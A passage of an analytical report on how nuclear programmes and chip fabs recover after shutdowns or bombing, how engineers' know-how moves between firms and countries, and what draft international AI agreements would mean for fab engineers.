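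Iran may also have another enrichment plant. It told the IAEA about one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November, in which the agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Six days later, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

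Estimates of how long Iran needs to recover range from a few months to many years, partly because they measure different things. In *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, a July 2025 article for the Washington think tank CSIS, Mark Cancian and Chris Park separate the time needed to rebuild the whole programme from the shorter time needed to build one weapon with what survived. The first four estimates in the table come from their article. The later estimate by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, comes from Kikar HaShabbat's *חמישה חודשים של מלחמה*, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*. The last comes from *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), an interview with Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years.

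| Who | When | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment | June 2025 | How far the strikes set the programme back | Several months |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | By July 2025 | How far the strikes set back Iran's ability to develop weapons | "Many years" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | By July 2025 | Time to get a few cascades enriching again | Months |
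| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis | By July 2025 | Time to build one weapon | Within a year |
| James Acton | August 2026 | Time to build one weapon if left undisturbed | Under a year, perhaps much less |
| Ephraim Asculai | November 2026 | How much longer the damage will delay the programme | Perhaps only two or three years |

The Israeli and leaked American assessments of 2025 do conflict, since both concern the whole programme. The main unknowns are how many centrifuges survived, what Iran moved before the bombing and whether it can reach its uranium. Hardly anyone argues that Iran lacks the staff. Asculai thinks Iran still has the people and know-how it needs, and at least most of the equipment. Cancian and Park think Iran can replace the dead scientists over time, though they expect fear to hamper recruitment. Iranian state television agrees about the know-how, under the headline *Iran's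 nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (Press TV, 2026). Iran has an interest in convincing its enemies that bombing is futile, and Israeli analysts have an interest in warning that the danger remains.

At Iran's earlier pace of about 100 new centrifuges a month, replacing 18,000 would take 15 years, though Iran would need fewer if it built only the faster types. Building three cascades of about 170 machines each would take around five months, and Iran would not need to build any if one in eight of the idle machines still works. So Grossi could expect enrichment within months while others expected full recovery to take years.

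In 2019 Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow a day after announcing it. Seventeen months after the strikes of 2025, nobody outside Iran knows of any enrichment, although most of the same people are probably available. That suggests restart speed depends a great deal on the plants. But Iran's leaders may have decided to wait, since the United States has threatened to bomb again if enrichment resumes. Iran may also have restarted somewhere without inspectors knowing, since they can't see the sites.

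### Could a new team do as well?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, gives the strongest reason to think that inherited skill matters less than the history of the first bombs suggests. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he looked at how twenty countries had developed centrifuges and at formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Fourteen countries got centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, credits Kemp with the estimate that a plant able to supply one bomb a year would need a team of a few engineers and a few dozen technicians.

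If Kemp is right, retained designers can save at most the time a small new team would need to develop a centrifuge. That could still be several years, and a state that already has a working design would keep that advantage. His evidence also concerns developing a simple machine, whereas Iran's rotor makers had to produce thousands of advanced ones, which depends on workshops, suppliers and steady quality.

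Iraq's experience only partly supports Kemp. Its centrifuge team started in 1987 and made slow progress until German engineers brought European design data in August 1988. By June 1990 the team had built four machines and tested one with uranium. It learned quickly, but with the foreign help that Kemp thinks a state can do without.

### Good managers and full storerooms

The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts more weight on management. His *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) counts 17 projects to build a nuclear weapon. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those three took about 17 years on average. If bombs were simply getting easier to make, as Kemp's account would suggest, the later projects should have been faster.

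Hymans thinks the later projects slowed down because rulers in countries with weak institutions interfered with their scientists and undermined their professional pride. China was the exception among poorer states because a capable manager, Nie Rongzhen, ran the bomb project without political interference (Carnegie Endowment 2013, summarizing a review of the book). The reviewer accepts that good management matters but notes that Hymans aims to prove a much more ambitious theory.

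Kemp and Hymans can both be right, because Kemp counted countries that obtained a centrifuge and Hymans counted countries that finished a bomb. Hymans also found that earlier nuclear experience does not explain why some countries finished faster. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had no experience to draw on and finished within six years, while most later states had run a research reactor for years before they started. This is evidence against a simple link between experience and speed, though running a small research reactor is poor training for enriching uranium.

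Hymans's averages hide wide differences. The three later successes took 5 years in South Africa, 18 in Pakistan and 29 in North Korea, so one more quick or slow project would shift the average by several years. The length of a project also doesn't predict how fast a country restarts. North Korea was the slowest of all the successful projects, but its crews restarted their reactor within three months in 2003. Iran had no bomb after a quarter of a century by his count, but it has restarted plants in days. In a restart, people mostly repeat work they have already learned to divide among themselves, so it depends less on gifted managers than a first build does.

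Management may matter more where a country has to rebuild, since a government can keep its specialists and still waste their time. According to Amir al-Sa'di, Saddam's former scientific adviser, Saddam let any scientist in Iraq present an idea to him as a gift, and people who stood to gain then lobbied for it. One result was an electromagnetic gun meant to shoot down aircraft, an idea al-Sa'di thought ridiculous. Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, who had run the weapons design group before 1991, led the work with several former colleagues. His documents called for projectile speeds of up to 10,000 metres per second, but the highest speed reached was 885.

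A third explanation for Iran's speed is that it had machines and enriched uranium in store. Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) reports on a conference where Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, warned that Iran could reach nuclear weapons capability within weeks if it keeps its enriched uranium and continues to run advanced centrifuges. Avner Vilan, a former Israeli security official, argued there that destroying only the uranium, the surviving centrifuges or the technical expertise would not end the programme.

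Stored machines explain Iran's early steps, up to January 2021, but not the later expansion, which relied mostly on new machines. Stored enriched uranium reduces the work left to do once a plant is running, so it brings a bomb closer without shortening the restart.

### What governs each part of the wait

Leaders decide when the wait begins and can make it last for years. Iraq never got past it, and North Korea's reactor stood idle for four years after its government abandoned the agreement, though missing equipment probably explains some of the delay. Pollack argued in Arms Control Wonk in 2010 that the timetable for an Iranian bomb depended more on the leaders' decisions than on technical milestones.

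Once a government decides to restart, how long it takes usually depends mostly on the condition of the plant. An intact plant with material in store can restart within days or weeks, and a damaged one takes months. If bombing has destroyed the plant, repair can take years, and in Iraq nobody attempted it.

Keeping operators saves the most time when the plant is otherwise ready to restart. Without them, a plant that could restart in a week would have to wait for new staff to train. The Palisades restart suggests that even experienced reactor operators can need many months to requalify under American rules. But when repairs take longer than training, as at Palisades, keeping the operators may save little or no time.

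Makers and repairers save little time when a plant is intact, but after a bombing they largely determine how fast a country can replace its machines. So rotor makers and maintenance crews are more important to Iran's recovery now than the operators who restarted Fordow in 2019. Managers and designers have their greatest effect when a state has to build something new.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

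The table's seven restarts are too few to establish that a state with its staff and plant intact will restart within a few months. All seven were quick, but if each had a 35 per cent chance of taking longer than five months, seven quick ones in a row would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. The seven were also not independent, because the same crews worked on more than one of North Korea's restarts and the same government ordered all of Iran's. If each country counts as a single case, two quick restarts would happen about 5 per cent of the time even if the chance of a slow one were 78 per cent.

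The table is even less reliable because it includes only countries that tried to restart. A government that has let its staff go and its plant decay is less likely to try, so its delay never appears. Cancian and Park note that Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Nobody outside the country knows how long it would have needed. The dates also mark different achievements, from the first gas fed into a centrifuge to a satellite image of a reactor at work, so their average would have no clear meaning.

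## What chip-fab engineers know and how it moves

A fab makes computer chips by building up circuits layer by layer on blank silicon wafers, which takes about three months. The engineers who oversee this work have process knowledge, meaning everything, written or unwritten, that a crew needs to run a particular production line well. Like the reactor operators at Yongbyon, they know the quirks of a single site. But they depend on machines from suppliers in several countries, and their employers replace the process every few years.

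### What a process engineer does

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, counted more than a hundred main steps in making a mid-1990s chip, such as coating, etching and cleaning, and these comprised hundreds of operations. The most advanced chips now take more than a thousand. Many of the mid-1990s steps rested on "art and know-how rather than science", and engineers found them hard to reproduce on different equipment.

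Each process engineer looks after a few of these steps. The machines drift because parts wear and residue builds up inside them, so the engineer measures test wafers, corrects the settings and decides when to stop a machine for cleaning. The aim is to protect the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Small losses multiply from step to step. In a hypothetical 500-step process, about 61 per cent of the chips would survive if each step ruined one in 1,000, but only about 8 per cent would if each step ruined one in 200.

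Yield also sets the price of a good chip:

cost of a working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield)

A fab that loses a fifth of its chips pays 25 per cent more for each one it can sell. Appleyard and colleagues simulated these costs for eight memory-chip processes. One producer that entered the market early with a poor yield paid almost $14 more per chip than the producer with the best yield, when a chip cost about $15 before yield losses.

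Finding out why yield has fallen is slow because a fault in one step may show up only after dozens of others. Engineers trace which machines the bad wafers went through, then run test wafers with one setting changed at a time. The cause can be something nobody thought to record. Intel's engineers found that barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water affected their results, and that the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect. An engineer copying the recipe would have had no reason to measure the hose, just as nobody making Fogbank had known to look for the impurity.

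### Recipes, people and toolmakers

| Where the knowledge is | Examples | How it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and control software | Machine settings, permitted ranges, alarms | As a file, but it works reliably only on matching machines |
| Manuals and fault records | Maintenance procedures, known patterns of failure | On paper or by computer, if someone wrote it down |
| Operators and engineers | How one machine behaves, where to look first when yield falls | By working side by side |
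| Toolmakers' service engineers | How to install, adjust and repair a type of machine | By visits to the fab, and partly by remote connection |

*The Role of Skill Upgrading in Manufacturing Performance* (Appleyard, 1997) compares a Japanese and an American fab. At the Japanese fab, each machine had an expert operator, the "key man", on every shift. The key man trained with the equipment engineers for three to twelve months and then taught the other operators. A manager said the fab was 95 per cent self-sufficient in maintenance and remarked of the toolmakers, "We end up teaching the employees of the vendors about their own equipment!" The Japanese fab ranked at or near the top of a group of fifteen fabs on all five measures of performance, while the American fab was in the bottom half. Engineers at the American fab spent about 80 per cent of their time on urgent problems. That fab was also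 changing its wafer size and introducing new processes, so training explains only part of the gap.

Few fabs could be so independent today. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, ASML's engineers help set up the machines and regularly maintain them inside customers' fabs, and the machines are of little use without that support.

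*Knowledge transfer and the limits to profitability* (Weber and Von Hippel, 2001) examines how chipmakers and toolmakers divided the work of solving 69 problems with yield, process or equipment in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Weber and Von Hippel interviewed 37 industry experts about these problems and sampled 398 occasions on which a user and a supplier of technology worked together or could have done so. The chipmaker owned the problem on 98.6 per cent of these occasions and chose who would work on it and where.

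The chipmaker often couldn't solve a fault alone. Weber (2002) concluded that each side had knowledge the other needed but couldn't pass it on quickly enough to avoid heavy losses. The remedy was to send problem solvers to the other company's site, which left the industry short of experts. The cases came from experts' memories of solved faults, so they probably leave out many that nobody solved.

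### How much the software has taken over

Fabs have been moving knowledge from people into software for decades. At the Japanese fab in the 1990s, an out-of-range measurement set off an alarm and brought up a list of steps for the operator. Weber proposed an internet toolkit for diagnosing and repairing machines remotely, and toolmakers now sell such services.

Software helps only with what sensors and people record. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Transferring Skills Getting Harder*, Selim Nahas of Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, said that a fab has an enormous amount of data, but that it is spread over systems that each work differently.

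In 2023 engineers at Lam Research, another toolmaker, tested how far algorithms could replace people. They simulated an etching step on a computer and had experts and algorithms each look for settings that met the target at the lowest cost. The experts did better early on, when they had little data, and the algorithms did better at the final fine-tuning. When an expert started and an algorithm finished, the cost was half that of an expert working alone.

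Those algorithms began with no knowledge of chipmaking. The AI systems of 2026 have learned from textbooks and can search years of maintenance logs, so they would probably need less human help at the start. Chipmakers rarely publish what such systems do in their fabs, so it is unclear from outside how much the balance between people and AI has shifted. An AI system still can't learn from what nobody has logged, and a technician has to notice that a new pump sounds different before anyone can log it. Where skill has moved into equipment, as with EUV, some of the people who have that skill now work for the toolmaker.

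### Copying a factory down to the pipes

In the 1990s Intel dealt with missing knowledge by introducing Copy Exactly, a method for moving a process from its development fab to production fabs. Engineers had to reproduce whatever might affect the process, including pipe diameters and the number of bends in the pipes, unless a change was unavoidable or brought an overwhelming advantage. They then compared the two fabs at four levels, from gas flows and temperatures up to finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than adjust another setting to compensate.

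| Process generation | Method | What happened at the new fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 micron | Traditional | Yields diverged near the end of the second year, and two later fabs needed months of special effort to catch up |
| 0.8 micron | Traditional | A three-month delay, then about a year to match the original yield |
| 0.5 micron | Copy Exactly | Two new fabs matched the original yield |
| 0.25 micron | Copy Exactly, extended to almost the whole factory | Yields matched from the first trial wafers |

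The method also made faults easier to find. When a subtle problem damaged the metal lines on some chips, engineers had only a few differences to check, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe.

These are Intel's own results, and the earlier and later fabs used different processes, so other improvements may have helped. The National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) describes the method as a concession that engineers did not fully understand the process and so had to copy the whole system. Intel also kept its development line running so that the new fabs could compare their results with it. A crew returning to an idle fab with no sister plant would have only the fab's own records to copy from.

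Appleyard and colleagues describe, under a pseudonym, a company whose practice closely resembles Intel's. It also moved people, bringing production staff to its development fab for six months to a year. A team of 20 to 30 then managed each process transfer, using a large binder that included a section on patterns of failure. The company kept the process running at the original fab for at least 12 months afterwards.

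A second company, its name also disguised, tried to introduce a process in which about 90 per cent of the steps were new, when 50 to 55 per cent was typical. No more than six months before the transfer, it switched to a production fab that used a different wafer size. The project ran about a year late. William Chen of ASE, a chip-packaging company, similarly recalled that taking over a process another firm had declared ready for manufacturing took "a painful year and two months".

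Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that results improved when development and production fabs had identical equipment and when they were close together. Some of what engineers learn applies only where they learned it, so a company loses part of that knowledge whenever it moves a process. Hatch and Mowery also found that yields improved more because of engineers' deliberate work than as a by-product of making more chips. The forgetting model counts only output as practice, so it might underestimate how much skill a fab would keep if its engineers continued experimenting at low volume.

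### What makes a new fab quick

Salomon and Martin (2008), in *Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance*, studied how long memory-chip makers took to build new plants and bring them into full operation. Companies with more experience were faster, and so were those that built when the whole industry had more experience. Plants abroad took longer, as did plants that used the newest technology. Companies also seemed to move faster when rivals had better technology, though only up to a point.

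The experience of the people who build a fab also matters. Blaschitz, quoted in Semiconductor Digest, said it takes 38 months to get from permits and design to the first wafers in the United States, and 34 in Europe. He said a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months, and named experience, especially among Taiwan's suppliers, as a main reason.

Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, found that chipmakers with high staff turnover performed significantly worse than their rivals, while careful selection and training sped up learning. Companies that hired people with experience elsewhere in the industry learned more slowly. Newcomers may bring habits that suit another fab, or companies may hire outsiders because they are already in trouble.

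Some know-how spreads without engineers changing jobs. The economists Goldberg and Juhász estimate that chipmakers learn by making each product and that a substantial part of this learning crosses borders. They attribute the spread partly to equipment and material suppliers, and to companies that design chips and pay others to make them. Both groups deal with fabs in several countries and can choose to withhold what they know.

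### Liang Mong-song and his three employers

Liang Mong-song worked on new processes at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, from 1992 to 2009. He then taught at a South Korean university and in 2011 joined Samsung, TSMC's main rival. TSMC sued him. An analysis that it commissioned found that Samsung's transistors had come to resemble its own more and more closely, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then he had been there for four years. In early 2015 Samsung had begun mass-producing 14 nm chips, months before TSMC's equivalent. ("14 nm" is the name of a process node, a generation of chip-making technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced.)

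Liang became joint chief executive of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, in October 2017, when it was having trouble with its 28 nm process. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm two years later, and by 2022 independent analysts had found a SMIC chip made with a 7 nm process. Liang submitted a resignation letter in December 2020 but did not leave. In it he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had gone from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, and that others had needed a decade or more.

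The timing suggests that Liang made a large difference at both companies, but he was not the only cause. Samsung already had a strong research staff and had developed processes jointly with IBM. SMIC had long recruited from TSMC, which claimed in a 2003 lawsuit that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees. SMIC had also bought foreign machines before export controls tightened. Liang's letter was part of a dispute with SMIC's board, so he had reason to praise his own record. His knowledge of which approaches fail probably saved each company time, but it took 2,000 engineers to turn that knowledge into working chips. His career may still be consistent with Hatch and Dyer's result, because an experienced leader has more to offer a company that is catching up than an ordinary recruit has to offer one that already learns well.

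### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has moved know-how openly and on a larger scale. In 2020 it announced a fab in Arizona, with production planned for 2024. Engineers hired in the United States went to Taiwan to train, many for a year or more. In a 2023 column quoted in DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News*, John Naughton stressed that documents alone had not transferred TSMC's skills and that people had to watch one another solve problems. In July 2023 TSMC delayed production to 2025, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, the year first planned.

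The latest yield figure TSMC has given dates from October 2024, when Rick Cassidy, who headed its American business, said that early yield in Arizona was about four percentage points above that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. The chief executive, C. C. Wei, later called the two yields comparable. TSMC had been making this generation of chips in Taiwan for about two years, so the Arizona crew was copying a well-understood process.

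TSMC's Arizona site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year of volume production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). Profit depends on prices and subsidies as well as yield, so this is only indirect evidence of skill. The head of Taiwan's National Development Council, who had visited the site, said the smooth trial run had surprised TSMC.

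People from Taiwan supplied much of that skill. World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈* (2026) reports that the first fab relied mainly on engineers sent from Taiwan when it began volume production. TSMC has since set up paid apprenticeships in Arizona, lasting 12 to 18 months for technicians who maintain the building and 18 to 24 months for those who look after equipment and processes. In February 2026 it added an 11-week course for newcomers, who can then apply for jobs. TSMC has more than 3,000 staff at the site and expects to need nearly 6,000 when three fabs are running. It also told the Taiwanese official that it had trouble getting visas for staff from abroad.

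TSMC is building its later fabs faster, as Salomon and Martin's findings would suggest. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, says that TSMC has cut the time it takes to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. Its first American projects took up to three years. The article attributes the gain to experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. In *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, Chen (2026) expected equipment to start arriving at the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027.

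### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China could not use TSMC's method of transfer for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, because no customer there has ever received an EUV machine. It recruited people instead. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. The account rests mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. They said the machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. They also said that working out how ASML's machines functioned would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers.

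In 2019, China began a drive to hire chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The recruits included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, who had sensitive knowledge and fewer obligations to an employer. Some worked under false names. A team of about 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components while cameras filmed each desk to record tacit knowledge. Those who succeeded got a bonus.

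China's machine was many times larger than ASML's and far cruder. Its main weakness was the optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, so former ASML employees would have known what the mirrors had to do but probably not how to make them. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, so China would be much faster if it met either date. China also has the advantage of knowing that the method works.

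Progress in 2026 has been gradual:

- In July a state-owned company in Shanghai began mass-producing machines for an older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, after absorbing teams from two Chinese firms. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports plans for about five this year and 20 in 2027, and says that the EUV prototype remains years from production.
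- In October a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).
- Landau Flint, a company founded in 2024 by a team building on research at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair. Its staff expected to need three to five years to prepare for series production, *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports.

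One of Landau Flint's smaller sources produces just over 15 watts and can run for more than 100 hours, whereas commercial machines need hundreds of watts for far longer. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald in *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that a one-off demonstration was possible but that a machine for large-scale production was unlikely within ten years. He said that controlling stray particles and the hydrogen inside the machine took decades of know-how. South Korea's chipmakers would lose from Chinese success, but Ahn's distinction between a prototype and a production machine matches what people inside the project told Reuters. The ASML veterans seem to have saved China years in reaching a prototype, but nobody has shown that they can do the same for the mirrors or for reliability.

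### Laws against taking skills abroad

| Government | Measure | Whom it covers | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export rule, October 2022 | American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the country | Supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence |
| Taiwan | Amended security laws, 2022 | People with access to listed key technologies | Passing them to China or other foreign powers, with prison terms of 5 to 12 years |
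| South Korea | Industrial technology law, with heavier fines from July 2025 | People with access to "national core technology" | Taking it abroad, with at least three years in prison |
| Netherlands | Planned screening | Staff at universities and other "knowledge institutions" | Access to sensitive technology for people who pose a risk |

The American rule applied to Chinese fabs making logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, and to the more advanced kinds of memory. It covered servicing machines as well as shipping them. Within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew people from the memory-chip maker YMTC. In 2023 the government exempted most Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule then applied mainly to those working for Chinese companies. Dozens of senior managers at Chinese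 chip companies held American passports. Some stayed with their Chinese companies, including Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, who gave up his American citizenship.

A rule based on citizenship can't cover most of the engineers whose knowledge matters. The Shenzhen recruits had worked in the Netherlands, and presumably many had never been American. European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track its former staff, and enforcing confidentiality agreements across borders has proved difficult. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and continued to work in Beijing.

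Prosecutors in Taiwan and South Korea have charged people over the transfer of chip technology. In August 2025 Taiwan charged three people over data on TSMC's 2 nm process. One had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, and prosecutors said he wanted the data to help his new employer sell its machines to TSMC. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over Samsung memory technology that had gone to CXMT, a Chinese company. They alleged that an engineer had copied details of hundreds of process steps into a notebook by hand, and that CXMT had then recruited former Samsung staff and adapted the process to its own machines. If so, the notes alone were not enough for CXMT to use the process.

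It is hard to say how much these laws have slowed China's chipmakers. Reuters' sources said that export restrictions as a whole had held them back for years, but those restrictions include the ban on machines. SMIC went on making 7 nm chips after October 2022. The laws probably deter engineers with careers and families in Taiwan or South Korea more than retired engineers who are offered a house.

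### Fabs that stopped and started again

Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, closed its fab in Kofu in October 2014. In 2022 it decided to spend 90 billion yen on reopening the building, and it held an opening ceremony in April 2024. Kofu had made chips on 150 and 200 mm wafers. The new line was for power chips on 300 mm wafers, with volume production planned for 2025, but demand from electric-car makers then weakened. When Renesas closed plants in those years, it generally offered staff transfers or early retirement. Little public information exists on where Kofu's workers went or how many returned. After nearly ten years, much of what they knew would have been about machines that were no longer there.

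Staff at the fab in Lehi, Utah, had a better chance of staying. Micron stopped making an unusual type of memory chip there in 2021 and sold the fab to Texas Instruments, which planned to offer the workers jobs. Texas Instruments took over in October 2021 and began producing its own, quite different chips 14 months later, in December 2022.

Neither fab went back to its old process, so neither shows how quickly a retained crew could resume one. A closer case is another Renesas fab, at Naka, where a fire in March 2021 damaged about two dozen machines. The fab restarted four weeks later and returned to its previous output in about three months. The crew had stayed, most of the plant was intact, and customers and toolmakers helped find replacement machines. The operators had lost only a month's practice, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of a freeze of several years.

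### Fab, reactor and centrifuge staff compared

| | Reactor site (Yongbyon) | Centrifuge programme (Iran) | Advanced fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About 1,000 scientists and technicians in 2004 | Unknown, but perhaps a few dozen for a small, basic plant | About 2,000 per fab in Arizona |
| Outside suppliers | Few, mostly at home | Needed foreign magnets and materials, then made more at home | Constant, including some suppliers with no substitute |
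| How soon skills go out of date | Hardly at all on the same reactor | Slowly | A new process every two or three years |

The figure for a small centrifuge plant is Kemp's estimate. The fab figure is TSMC's planned staff of 6,000 divided by three. It includes people who don't work on wafers but leaves out the toolmakers' engineers and the suppliers of chemicals and parts. An advanced fab therefore depends on more people than a centrifuge plant does, and many of them work for other companies. Keeping a fab's own staff on the payroll, as Iran did at Natanz, would preserve a smaller share of the skill needed to run it than at a centrifuge plant.

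Chipmaking skills also go out of date faster than nuclear ones. The crew that restarted Yongbyon's reactor in 2003 could use what it had learned in the 1980s, and Iran was still running its first type of centrifuge in 2025. Chipmakers were already replacing their main processes every two or three years in the 1990s. During the move to 7 nm, a training manager at the memory-chip maker Micron told Semiconductor Engineering that course material could be obsolete within a year. In the same article, David Fried of the software company Coventor said an entirely new team was developing 7 nm and had not learned the lessons of 16 and 14 nm.

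An engineer can fall behind the frontier without forgetting what they know, however. Someone who ran a 7 nm line in 2020 can still run that line, provided it keeps its machines and the engineer stays in practice. If a fab stood idle while others moved on, its crew's knowledge would still fit its own equipment. But the toolmakers might stop making spare parts for that equipment and move their service engineers to newer models. The fab would then face the problem that Polaroid's rescuers had with their missing chemicals.

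## What an AI agreement could do with fab engineers

No country has yet agreed to limit its own production of AI chips, but researchers have drafted agreements that would require such limits. Most of the detail in these drafts concerns machines and AI researchers. An agreement would also have to settle what happens to fab engineers, because their skills partly determine how soon a country that withdrew could make AI chips again.

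### What the proposals would do

The fullest draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues fear that it could cause human extinction, and propose a halt that might last for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system, and gather nearly all AI chips into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree.

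Fabs could stay open under the draft agreement. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the fab to the building where it would run, and a fab they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The governing council, at first only the United States and China, could cap yearly production so that no country built up the capacity to race ahead after leaving the agreement. The caps would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, so most fab engineers would probably keep their jobs.

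The rules for selling chipmaking machines are stricter than those for selling chips. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book, explains why in its notes on the treaty. AI chips usually last only a few years, while a country that joined the treaty, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep making chips for many years.

Scher and colleagues also describe a stricter fallback in case monitoring fails. Governments would ban all new AI chips, and inspectors would check that fabs had closed or were making other kinds of chip. Three of the same researchers had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). They argued that rival governments could easily verify compliance, because only a few dozen advanced fabs would have to stop and satellites and electricity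 records would show whether they had. Their list of 35 possible measures includes tracking key researchers but does not mention the staff of closed fabs.

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict research that advances the fabrication of AI chips or makes their designs faster or more efficient. A technical body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which they could not fund, host, supervise or teach. *Article VIII* from *If Anyone Builds It* contains the same ban on teaching and restricts a wider range of AI research. Governments could still teach their own students under the UN's 2006 request to refuse specialised nuclear teaching to Iranians, but the MIRI draft would limit teaching in every member country.

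American and Chinese officials could check on research by interviewing people who have worked in restricted fields or now work in neighbouring ones, and by tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues would extend this to chip engineers only if governments were willing to pay for it. They think monitoring the companies would be cheaper, since a small group of engineers would struggle to build a fab on their own.

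The cost depends on how many people the monitoring covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI-hardware companies employ about a million people, but more than half of these work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and much else. They think there may be only a few thousand crucial researchers. An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. That seems low for fabrication, since Liang Mong-song said more than 2,000 engineers had worked on SMIC's advance to 7 nm alone. It may be about right for the number of people who could lead such a team.

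Other proposals contain even less about staff. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight of them. Five include protection for whistleblowers, four include interviews or other human intelligence, three include fab inspections, and two, both from MIRI, include monitoring of researchers' employment. The count of fab inspections may be slightly low, because the paper lists none for the MIRI draft, which would monitor chip production on site. None of the paper's categories covers jobs or pay for people whose work an agreement would end.

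In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues note that technical experts might lose their work because of the agreement. They cite the International Science and Technology Center's grants to former Soviet weapons scientists as evidence that incentives can complement penalties, but they don't develop this into a programme. They are more specific about people who own AI chips. Governments could pay these owners for their chips, or offer them cheap electricity in return for moving the chips to a monitored building.

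A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, while inspectors watched. The withdrawal article has no provision about the engineers. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce and give North Korea as an example. In December 2002, North Korean crews began cutting the inspectors' seals ten days after the government announced the restart. A government that has decided to resume may not spend a year dismantling its equipment in an orderly way.

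### What a research ban would do to skills

Under the MIRI draft, production crews in open fabs would stay in practice, because running an existing process is not research. But the teams that prepare the next process node would have to stop their work or do it under monitoring. After ten years, a country might still make its old chips well but have few people who had ever brought a new process into production.

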